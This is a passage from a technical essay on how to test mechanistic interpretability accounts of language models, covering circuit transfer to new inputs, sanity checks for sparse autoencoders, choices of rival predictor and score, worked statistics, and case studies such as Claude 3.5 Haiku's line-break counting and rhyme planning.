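G is the average log-probability of the verb that fits the original sentence minus that of the verb that fits the other sentence. G* is the same difference when the model reads the other sentence, and G′ is the difference on the original sentence after patching. Sufficiency is (G − G′)/(G − G*). On held-out sentences from the original template, G was 3.48, G* was −3.48 and G′ was −2.29, so sufficiency was 5.77/6.96, or 83 percent. It was 82 percent with 13 new subjects and 85 percent with 36 new pairs of verbs. The circuit therefore seems to carry grammatical number in general, not facts about particular nouns.

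### New templates and natural text

The circuit also did well on most new constructions. Its sufficiency was 89 and 80 percent for two kinds of relative clause, 78 percent for simple sentences and 82 percent for 80 examples from Wikipedia. But when Yao and colleagues added an adverb after the second noun, as in "The key to the cabinet usually", sufficiency fell to 42 percent. G′ was then +0.56, so the patched model still favoured the original verb on average. Five other changes to the template left sufficiency between 81 and 88 percent. The Wikipedia result did not reveal the problem with adverbs, so a good average on natural text can miss a failure that a designed template exposes.

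Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer more systematically, though their circuits were made of connections between model components and used no SAE features. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and scored it on related variants. Of 136 pairs across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7.

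One task gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what a box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues counted any loss above their estimate of the noise as a failure, so some failures were smaller than this. On the repeated-sequence completion task, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

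Comparing the lists of parts takes less work than testing transfer, but it can mislead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that two groups of agreement templates produced circuits in GPT-2 small with almost no overlap. It concludes that circuits found on available samples may not be reliable on unseen templates. Low overlap alone doesn't establish this conclusion, though it may be true.

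In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. These circuits also consist of connections between components, not SAE features. Circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but so did circuits from repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency. Connections found for only one frequency range generally helped on the others too. The connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

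When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, even those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit may therefore seem to transfer to new inputs because of the rejected connections.

They did not test features inside components, so the question remains open for SAE and transcoder features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, compared graphs of cross-layer transcoder features from five wordings of each factual prompt. The average overlap, measured as the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.29 for prompts about paintings to 0.47 for prompts about US state capitals. The 50 states gave 1,225 comparisons, which is the number of possible pairs of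 states, so these figures seem to reflect a change of subject as well as of wording. Nobody has shown from these graphs that the features from one wording would be enough for another.

### Another language or format

An arithmetic circuit can fail to transfer when only the notation changes. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) located the neurons that each of 13 models uses for sums such as "44 + 22 =". They then gave the models the same sums in words, and median accuracy fell from 87.4 percent with digits to 36.4 percent in English, 17.9 percent in Spanish and 6.8 percent in Italian.

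For each sum written in words, the researchers added up the estimated effects of the neurons they had found using sums in digits. The median correlation between this total and a correct answer was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. The method predicts failure better than success. The model was almost always wrong when the total was low, and when it was high the model was right more often but could still fail.

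De Varda and colleagues did not base their predictions on a written account of the model. They used no SAE features, did not describe what the neurons compute, and had to run the model on each test sum to obtain the total. Classifiers built on SAE features, covered in a later section, face similar shifts.

### Odd inputs

In the strongest tests, researchers use the account to choose inputs on which the model should behave unexpectedly, such as the character sequences that disrupt Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-break counting. An account that correctly predicts such behaviour is hard to dismiss as a restatement of what the model usually does.

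A failure at a lower level can suggest a test of this kind. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons near their circuit's output work only directly after a noun phrase. Testing this would take new sentences. If they are right, the circuit should also do badly when a remark between commas separates the second noun from the verb, and it should recover if the adverb moves to the start of the sentence.

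Failures on odd inputs are harder to interpret when the account uses SAE features, because the SAE may work badly on those inputs. Kharlapenko and colleagues had this problem when they averaged activations over many prompts and passed the result to an SAE. It returned more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. They attribute this partly to the average being unlike the single activations they had trained the SAE on. Researchers should therefore compare the reconstruction error on odd inputs with the error on ordinary text before attributing a failure to the account.

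### How information about the test leaks

A test input can be new to the researchers and still have influenced the account, for example by being in the SAE's training text. The SAE is trained to fit that text, so it may reconstruct passages from it better than new ones. A single sentence among billions of tokens probably matters little, but a whole genre may matter a lot. Sentences written after the SAE is final can't have been in its training text, but only text of a different kind can reveal whether the account depends on the genres the SAE was trained on.

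Labelling is a more direct way for test inputs to influence the account. The researchers must exclude from the test any passages they used to name a feature, choose between candidate labels or set thresholds.

Near-duplicates are the easiest kind of overlap to overlook. Yao and colleagues drew the subjects of their original sentences from 16 nouns, so each noun appeared on average in 25 of the 400 pairs used to find the circuit. A held-out sentence using the same nouns only recombines familiar words, so the separate test with new nouns was needed. Likewise, de Varda and colleagues used the same 2,000 sums in every format, so their result applies to new notation but not to new sums.

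The remedy is to hold out whole groups, such as every sentence with a given noun, but the groups have to be large enough to keep near-duplicates together. Palit and colleagues also predicted how accurate a probe is at each layer from the shape of its attribution graphs. They kept all the graphs for one concept at one layer on the same side of the split, and their predictions explained 84 percent of the variance. Neighbouring layers of the same concept could still fall on opposite sides, and from the early-middle layers onwards the overlap between neighbouring graphs was about 0.9, so near-duplicates may have raised the score. Holding out every layer of a concept would be a stricter test.

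### Inputs that separate the account from its rivals

Even a completely new input is useless for comparing two predictors that expect the same result. Suppose the account and a rival each make a yes-or-no prediction for N inputs and disagree on D of them. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together. Where they disagree, exactly one is right. If the account is right on W of those D inputs, its lead in plain accuracy is

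(2W − D) / N

In the invented registration, one rival predicts an error whenever the two nouns differ in number. Its predictions differ from the account's on 150 of the 400 fragments, so the account could lead by as much as 0.375. If the researchers instead used 400 newspaper sentences and the predictions differed on only four, the lead could not exceed 0.01, however good the account was.

Researchers can fix this by including many inputs on which the predictors disagree. The overall score then no longer shows how often the account is right on ordinary text, so they should report results on these inputs separately from the rest. They should also keep some inputs on which all the predictors agree, because if the model behaves differently there, that counts against all of them.

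The same reasoning applies to labels. One transcoder feature in Palit and colleagues' graphs for truthfulness activates strongly on names of cities and countries. They class it as a falsehood detector because false statements in their data often pair a country with the wrong city, as in "The Capital of France is Berlin". The labels "falsehood" and "place name" both predict activity on that sentence. Two other inputs separate them, since only "place name" predicts activity on "The capital of France is Paris" and only "falsehood" predicts it on "Two plus two is five".

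### Why new prompts don't test the labels

Scoring a circuit's faithfulness on new prompts can't test the labels on its components, because the faithfulness formula doesn't use them. Friedman and colleagues divide interpretation into finding the components and explaining what each one does, and a faithfulness score tests only the first.

Rai and colleagues show that a wrong explanation can score well. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for a single circuit, using an equal mix of sums and the box task. On held-out prompts, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 for sums and 0.70 for boxes. Yet a circuit found on sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of these circuits. It would have been wrong to describe the mixed circuit as one mechanism, but its held-out scores would not have shown this.

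To test the labels, researchers need a prediction that changes when the labels change. Birardi and Paulo label transcoder features by applying fixed rules to their activity on a few related prompts. A feature whose activity peaks just before the model would write "Austin" is labelled "Say (Austin)". They then use the labels to choose which features to change. To make the model write "Austin" instead of another state's capital, they suppress features named after the original state, its capital or one of its cities, and amplify those named after Texas, Austin or Dallas.

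Swaps based on the automatic labels redirected the model to Austin from 40 of the other 49 states. For the Texas side of the swap, the researchers also tried 22 features that a person had chosen and labelled, which worked in 38 cases. When they shuffled the labels among those 22 features, the swap never worked.

These counts are generous because the researchers tried up to seven combinations of labels for each swap, searched for a suitable strength and kept the best result. Their results with fixed settings are closer to a test of a prediction made in advance. The table shows how often each method produced the target answer, in percent.

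| Subject | Labelled features, best result | Labelled features, fixed settings | Random features, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8 | 31.4 | 4.6 |
| Authors of books | 77.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Company founders | 41.7 | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Painters' first names | 18.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

The labels beat random features on every subject, though only slightly for painters. Birardi and Paulo developed their method on state capitals and fixed its thresholds before the main run, so the other three subjects are a fair test of the labelling rules on new material. They relaxed the definition of a success after reading outputs that a stricter rule had rejected, but applied the new definition to every method.

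The choice of outcome mattered as much as the choice of inputs. At the fixed settings, random features removed the original answer in 83 percent of the state swaps, against 93 percent for labelled features. On the other three subjects, random features removed it more often than labelled ones did. Predicting that the original answer would disappear would therefore have been a weak test of the labels, because only the appearance of the right new answer distinguished labelled features from random ones.

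## Choosing the rival predictions and the score

A correct prediction supports an account only if a simpler predictor would have got it wrong. Researchers should therefore run simpler predictors on the same inputs. Each of these rivals represents a different reason the account might predict well without being a good explanation.

| Rival | How to build it | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest outcome | Always predict what the model does most often. | The account can tell some inputs apart. |
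| Surface rule | Use something anyone can read off the text, such as whether two nouns differ in number. | The account goes beyond an obvious property of the text. |
| Past behaviour | Show people or a language model the earlier inputs and the model's answers, but not the account. | The account adds to a record of what the model has done. |
| The model's confidence | Predict an error where the model gives its options nearly equal probability. | The account finds errors that the output probabilities don't reveal. |
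| Dense probe | Train a classifier on the whole activation, using the same labelled examples. | The SAE features predict better than the activations they come from. |
| Random directions of matched size | Repeat an intervention in random directions, changing the activation by the same amount. | The effect depends on the chosen feature and not only on the size of the change. |
| SAE with randomised parts | Fix part of an SAE at random values, train the rest and build an account from it in the same way. | The prediction depends on what the SAE learned. |
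| SAE trained on an untrained model | Train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights, then use its features to predict the real model. | The features reflect something the model learned, beyond the statistics of the text. |

The confidence rival needs the model's output on the test sentence and the dense probe needs the model's activations, whereas the script in the invented registration uses only the text. An account that loses to either rival may still be a correct explanation, even though it predicts the model's behaviour less well. The past-behaviour rival matters most for judging whether the account is useful, because anyone can record a model's answers without looking inside it.

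### Random directions and random dictionaries

Ablating a strongly active feature changes the activation a lot, which may disturb the model regardless of what the feature represents. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, ablating feature 3 removes a vector of length 5, so a matched control removes a vector of the same length that points in a random direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend other controls, such as edits that should have no effect, replacement values that occur naturally, and measurements of outputs that the edit should not change.

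Researchers can also replace the whole dictionary with random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, compares SAE features with neurons and random directions. About half of all random directions have a positive activation on any given token, so the researchers kept only the 24 strongest per token, the same number as for the SAE. They also tested each feature on passages written for a different feature's name. On these mismatched passages, neurons and random directions scored 36 to 66 percent, compared with 2 to 4 percent for SAE features. A high score for a neuron or a random direction may therefore mean only that it is active on almost any text.

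A trained dictionary can clearly outperform a random one. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, matched equivalent items across formal systems, such as the same theorem in two proof languages. They gave rare features more weight, ranked the candidates by similarity, and scored each method by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. For matching theorems between Lean 4 and HOL Light, SAE features scored 0.898 and a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity scored 0.349. SAE features scored higher on every task, though for computer programs the scores were only 0.464 and 0.417.

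Giving rare features extra weight mattered as much as the choice of dictionary. Without that weighting, the SAE scored 0.225 on matching Arabic terms to English ones, while the random dictionary with it scored 0.425. A fair comparison therefore has to process both dictionaries the same way. Matching terms is also quite different from predicting a model's behaviour.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one part of an SAE at random values and trained the rest as usual. Freezing the decoder leaves every feature with a random direction. Freezing the encoder means that random weights and a learned threshold determine which inputs activate each feature. In a "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

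The table gives their results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Probing accuracy measures how well a single feature classifies texts, for instance by sentiment or language, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing score is the average of how often an edit changes the intended fact, such as which country Paris is in, and how often it leaves other facts about Paris unchanged.

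| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Feature labels also scored well for SAEs that were not fully trained. When language models used the labels to predict whether a feature would be active on a passage, their accuracy was 0.87 for the best of these baselines and 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these metrics do not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs.

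Their summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because it takes the best baseline for each metric and no single baseline did well on all of them. The frozen decoder came close on probing but scored only 0.554 on editing, where an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. Across layers, models and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each variant had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines equal trained SAEs.

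The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing, but it is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, which can change freely during training. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the free part shrank to 0.31 but the editing score fell only to 0.681, so the objection weakens the result without eliminating it.

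Some of the gaps are also close to the noise in the metrics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds. Two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 on single-feature probing, or 0.016 on label scores, for the difference to be reliable. The probing gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder (0.029) would therefore be too small to trust from single runs, but the gap in label scores would be large enough. Averaging over three runs lowers these thresholds.

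Chanin also trained SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. SAEs that recovered the features better tended to score higher on probing, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. But another benchmark, which measures how well an SAE removes a misleading association such as gender with profession, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Before using any score to compare accounts, researchers can check it by applying it to one predictor they know is perfect and one they know is useless.

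None of these experiments used an account to predict a language model's behaviour. We don't yet know whether an account built from a half-random SAE would predict agreement errors as well as one built from a trained SAE. The experiments show that good labels and successful edits can't replace that comparison.

### SAEs trained on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the original and randomised models, had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by AUC. The scores were similar for original and randomised models.

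The control gave each token fresh random noise every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. Sample features from this control scored around 0.5, while sixteen from the original 6.9-billion-parameter model scored between 0.63 and 0.99.

The control suggests that randomised models do so well because a network with random weights still gives a token the same starting vector each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for that token. One feature from a randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the original models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Only the original model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

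In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters accepted the result but blamed the scoring method, because "active on this token" is the easiest kind of label to confirm. One pointed out that Anthropic had trained SAEs on a random one-layer model in 2023. Anthropic's researchers also found many single-token features, but could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues similarly claim that average label scores don't show SAEs learning more from trained models than from random ones, not that SAEs learn nothing more.

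This supports the features more than it supports the scores. In the invented agreement account, two of the four features record whether the word just read is a singular or plural noun. Single-token features from an untrained model could probably detect much of the same information. The features for the number of the subject are harder to replace, because they must stay active several words after the subject. A rival SAE trained on an untrained model would therefore test the noun features more severely than the subject features.

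### How strong the evidence is

How much a test needs to rule out depends on the claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four claims about SAE features, which the next table restates.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature. | Hand-picked passages on which the feature is active. | The label predicts on which new passages the feature will be active or inactive. | The label also survives near misses and counterexamples, and doesn't fit similar features. |
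| The features predict an outcome. | A correlation in the training data. | Good predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant rival. | The predictions carry over to other data with accurate probabilities, the rivals had the same labelled examples, and checks find no leaks or confounders. |
| The model uses the features in the stated way. | Features that are active together, or an edit without proper controls. | A targeted edit has the predicted effect. | Controlled changes of meaning have the expected effects, edits preserve the reconstruction error, and tests examine other routes through the model. |
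| The features can control behaviour on a task. | A few selected successes. | An improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities. | Rivals had equally careful selection and controls, and tests cover robustness, side effects and how long the effect lasts. |

If the agreement account beat its rivals on new sentences, that would be moderate evidence for the second claim. It would be much weaker evidence for the third, because the script that makes the predictions doesn't use the model's features. The table requires a "relevant" rival but doesn't specify which, and the choice of rival and score can determine the result.

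### Scoring the agreement example

Suppose the researchers test the invented agreement account again on 400 new fragments, this time drawing the distance between subject and verb at random. The model makes 80 errors. The account flags 70 fragments as errors and is right about 42. A surface rule flags all 200 fragments whose nouns differ in number and is right about 70.

| Predictor | Errors caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
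|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 42 of 80 | 28 of 320 | (42 + 292)/400 = 83.5% | (52.5% + 91.25%)/2 = 71.9% |
| Always "no error" | 0 of 80 | 0 of 320 | (0 + 320)/400 = 80% | (0% + 100%)/2 = 50% |
| Surface rule | 70 of 80 | 130 of 320 | (70 + 190)/400 = 65% | (87.5% + 59.4%)/2 = 73.4% |

The account is 3.5 points more accurate than "no error", but this lead could be luck. The two predictors disagree only on the 70 flagged fragments, where the account is right 42 times and "no error" 28 times. If each were equally likely to be right, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur with probability 0.12, so the difference isn't significant at the 5 percent level in an exact test. It would have been significant if 44 of the flagged fragments had been errors instead of 42.

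Whether the account beats the surface rule depends on the score. The rule catches 28 more errors than the account but raises 102 more false alarms. Accuracy gives a caught error and a false alarm equal weight, so the account wins by 18.5 points. Balanced accuracy divides caught errors by 80 and false alarms by 320, which makes one caught error worth four false alarms, so the rule wins by 1.6 points. The rule wins whenever a caught error is worth more than 102/28, or about 3.6, false alarms.

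Either weighting may be reasonable, depending on what the predictions are for, so the researchers need to choose the score before they see the results. In the invented registration, they chose balanced accuracy and required a lead of more than 5 points over the best rival. If the fragments are independent, an approximate 95 percent interval for the account's lead over the surface rule runs from −7.4 to 4.3 points. The whole interval is below 5, so the account fails. If the researchers switched to accuracy afterwards, they could report a large win from the same data.

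Despite the failure, the account is informative, because it separates cases that the surface rule treats alike. Of the 200 fragments that the surface rule flagged, the account also flagged 70. The model erred on 42 of those 70 (60 percent) and on 28 of the other 130 (22 percent). Researchers who care about this added information should register a separate comparison to measure it.

### Sample size and repeated templates

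Only disagreements can show which of two predictors is better, so researchers should work out in advance how many they need. If the account's true accuracy on its disagreements with "no error" is 60 percent, they would need about 194 disagreements to have an 80 percent chance of detecting its advantage at the 5 percent significance level. At 70 disagreements per 400 fragments, that takes about 1,100 fragments.

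This calculation assumes that every fragment is independent, which is unlikely if many come from one template. If the model is thrown by the phrase "to the very old and dusty", it may fail on all the fragments that contain it, and 25 such failures are closer to one observation than to 25. With m fragments per template and a correlation of ρ between outcomes in the same template, n fragments are worth roughly

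n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 400 fragments, 25 per template and ρ = 0.1, this gives 400/3.4, or about 118. Adding templates therefore helps more than adding fragments to each one.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) spreads its 50,000 examples per task over 1,000 prompt families of 50 queries each. At the same correlation, those examples would carry about as much information as 8,500 independent ones, which is still plenty. The invented registration is weaker here because it computes its interval by resampling individual fragments. A better version would use many more templates and resample whole templates, so that the interval reflects how much templates differ.

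### Coverage

Coverage is the share of test inputs for which the account makes a prediction. Suppose another account makes predictions for only 100 of the 400 fragments and is right on 95, an accuracy of 95 percent on those cases. If the researchers fill in "no error" for the other 300 and are right on 240, the total is 335 out of 400, or 83.75 percent. Over the whole test, this is about the same as the first account's 83.5 percent, although the narrower account may describe its own cases better.

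Filtering the data before the test also reduces coverage. Hoang and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly, which suits their study of what individual features do to the output but leaves no errors to predict. In their analysis of facts about cities, they also required each feature to be active in at least eight contexts. Those results therefore cover only 7,715 of 12,900 selected features (60 percent) for one SAE and 1,167 of 2,828 (41 percent) for another.

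A test report should give the number of inputs collected, the number within the account's range and the number with a prediction. It should give the score twice, once for the inputs with a prediction and once for all inputs in the test. The second score should use a fallback prediction, such as "no error", wherever the account makes no prediction. The researchers should register the fallback too.

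## Predicting the model's outputs

In the line-break study from the first section, Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku wraps prose at a fixed width, even though it reads tokens instead of characters and nothing in the text marks the width. They then used what they had learned to choose two characters that they predicted would disrupt the wrapping.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

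Attention heads do most of the counting. At each token, these components gather information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. Five heads in the model's first layer use the last newline as a reference point. Each attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens until the newline is out of reach. The amount of attention still on the newline therefore indicates how many tokens have passed. Tokens average about four characters, so this also gives an estimate of the number of characters, which the head corrects if the recent tokens are unusually long or short.

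A hypothetical head might attend only to the newline for 4 tokens, then attend to as many as 8 previous tokens. At 4 characters per token, it contributes an estimate of 4 × 4 = 16 characters while it attends to the newline, and (4 + 8) × 4 = 48 once the newline is out of range. Real heads differ in these two token counts, so the sum of their outputs is more precise than any single output. The five heads together explain 93 percent of the variance in the true count, and eleven heads from the first two layers explain 97 percent.

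The ten character-count features described earlier respond to the result. At most positions two of them are active, and their relative strength shows where the count lies between their peaks. The activations follow a curve that winds through six dimensions, and the ten features mark points along it. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They used the curve for much of their detailed work because the features break a simple structure into many pieces.

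Each newline carries a similar count of the width of the line it ends. Other heads, called boundary heads, compare this width with the current count. They rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. One such head would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but heads with other offsets distinguish the two cases. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be more.

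In the example from the first section, the line has used 42 of its 50 characters. The word "aluminum" needs 9 with its space and only 8 remain, so a late feature raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two largest inputs are a feature for the approaching boundary and a feature for saying "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues checked this last step on real text. They used averaged activations to derive a plane that separates words that fit from words that don't, and it identified where newlines belonged with an AUC of 0.91. They scored it against the correct newline positions rather than Haiku's outputs, so the result shows that the model holds enough information for the task, but doesn't test whether the account predicts what the model writes.

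### The "@@" prediction

Gurnee and colleagues looked for an input that would defeat the mechanism by examining what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program, use "@@" as a delimiter. There, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. This makes sense in a diff, where the count may need to start somewhere other than the newline. If the heads did the same in ordinary prose, "@@" in the middle of a line should upset the count and disrupt the line break.

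The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. Haiku had given the newline a probability of 0.79, but the insertion disrupted that prediction. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline.

They then tried 180 two-character strings at the same two positions, half of them a doubled character. Most strings changed the newline's probability moderately but left it the most likely token, and doubled characters were no more disruptive than mixed ones. A few strings, most of them related to code or delimiters, disrupted the prediction badly. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

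This control makes it less likely that "@@" was a lucky choice. If ten of the 180 strings did as much damage as "@@", a string picked at random would have about a 6 percent chance of being one of them. The control is weaker against the simpler explanation that code confuses a model reading prose, since most of the damaging strings looked like code. The link between attention and damage supports the account over this explanation, but code-like strings might attract attention and do their damage in some other way. Restoring the heads' original attention while leaving "@@" in place would help separate the two explanations.

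The effect also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two texts was shorter. Inserting "@@" changed its answer, whichever order the options came in. But when the text after "@@" was longer than the other option, Haiku correctly picked the other option as shorter. One would expect this if Haiku started counting at "@@", so the result is more informative than a general loss of accuracy.

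The paper doesn't report a registration, so readers have to infer from its narrative what came before the results.

| Part of the test | What was settled beforehand |
|---|---|
| The string | The researchers chose "@@" because of the heads' behaviour in diffs. |
| The direction of the effect | The mechanism implied that the heads would be distracted and the line break disrupted. |
| The size of the effect | They named no minimum drop in probability. |
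| The prompt | They used the aluminum prompt, which had already helped them build the account. |
| The 180 strings | They describe this control after the first result, and grouped the damaging strings as code-related after seeing them. |
| The length comparison | They present it as an extension of the first result. |

Features helped the researchers more in building the account than in making this prediction. They first trained probes and patched activations, without using features, and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that line width and character count were separate quantities. They learned what to look for from the graph of crosscoder features, which led them to the boundary heads. But they got the idea of trying "@@" from watching where heads attend, and someone who had found the same heads by another method could have had the same idea. The result is therefore direct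 evidence for the account of the heads and only indirect evidence for the features.

A stricter version would rank all 180 strings by how strongly the heads attend to them in code, record the ranking, and compare it with the drop in newline probability on several hundred new passages of different widths.

### Comparing numbers in another model

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, compares numbers by a simpler method than the curve rotation used to compare quantities for line breaks. They gave the model sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Its activations for numbers lie on a curve, but changing them along one straight direction was enough to change the answer.

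An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two representations. Six neurons in one layer respond to limited ranges of the numbers or compare the numbers within such ranges, and six in the next layer combine the results. The model computes which position holds the larger number, not the number itself. When the researchers patched activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, the first number.

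They fitted the direction for the first number on 128 examples and tested it on 400 others, where patching along it gave the expected answer 94 percent of the time. The separate test set mattered because patching along a direction fitted on only 16 examples gave the expected answer on all 16 but on only 69 percent of new ones.

This study used no SAE features and mostly predicted the results of interventions. The unaltered outputs left little to predict, because Qwen gave the right maximum for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. The result is evidence against extending the line-break account to comparison in general, but it doesn't contradict the account itself, which concerns another model and another task. Hindupur and colleagues also show that activations can contain a curve whose shape the model doesn't use for the task. A family of features that traces such a curve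 could therefore accurately describe what the model represents and still mislead people about how it computes the answer.

### From one graph to other prompts

Anthropic's attribution graphs rarely led to predictions as unusual as the one about "@@". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph, built from cross-layer transcoder features, has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct path. This account implies that the model will answer "Sacramento" if the prompt names Oakland, but we would expect the same answer just by assuming that the model knows its state capitals.

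To separate them, the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated California features found on the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and the grouping of features before measuring any effects, so they could not have relabelled a group to suit the result. Birardi and Paulo, as described earlier, made similar swaps across the states with automatic labels.

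Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. They call their cases existence proofs and say they can't guarantee that similar mechanisms operate in others.

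Frozen attention limits these predictions too. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the resulting graph, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. Using the graph to predict the effect of replacing "National" could therefore give the wrong answer.

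Ameisen and colleagues also tried to compute connections between features that would hold for every prompt. Many of the strongest connections linked unrelated features, because two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Giving more weight to pairs that are often active together made the connections easier to interpret. But the corrected weights depend heavily on how often features coincide in the text used to compute them, so they may not carry over to other kinds of text.

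For addition, the same paper derives a constraint that covers every problem. Before the threshold that decides whether a feature is active, its input is a sum of one part from each number, u(x) + v(y). It follows that

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs intermediate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The graphs contain such features. The derivation predicts only when features are active, not what the model answers.

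Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a simple method to avoid fitting explanations to examples they had already read. In what they called blind case studies on GPT-2 small, they picked a transcoder feature, traced what fed into it, and guessed what text would activate it before reading any of that text. For one feature, they guessed the semicolon between two references in a bracketed citation, and the examples confirmed this. They made only a few such predictions, all about a feature's activity rather than the model's outputs, but researchers could hide the test prompts in the same way when they predict outputs.

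### Testing whether models plan their rhymes

A model could write a rhyming line by improvising, choosing the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or by planning, choosing the word earlier and writing towards it. These accounts lead to different predictions. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected improvisation, but found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the newline, before the second line began. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the newline.

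The researchers then injected planned words into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. This is a better test than the carrot poem because it tries the same intervention on poems they did not pick one by one. But they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder misses some of these features or the model doesn't always plan, and the account provides no way to tell in advance which poems it covers.

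Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out what would count as planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write the word at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that prepares for the word.

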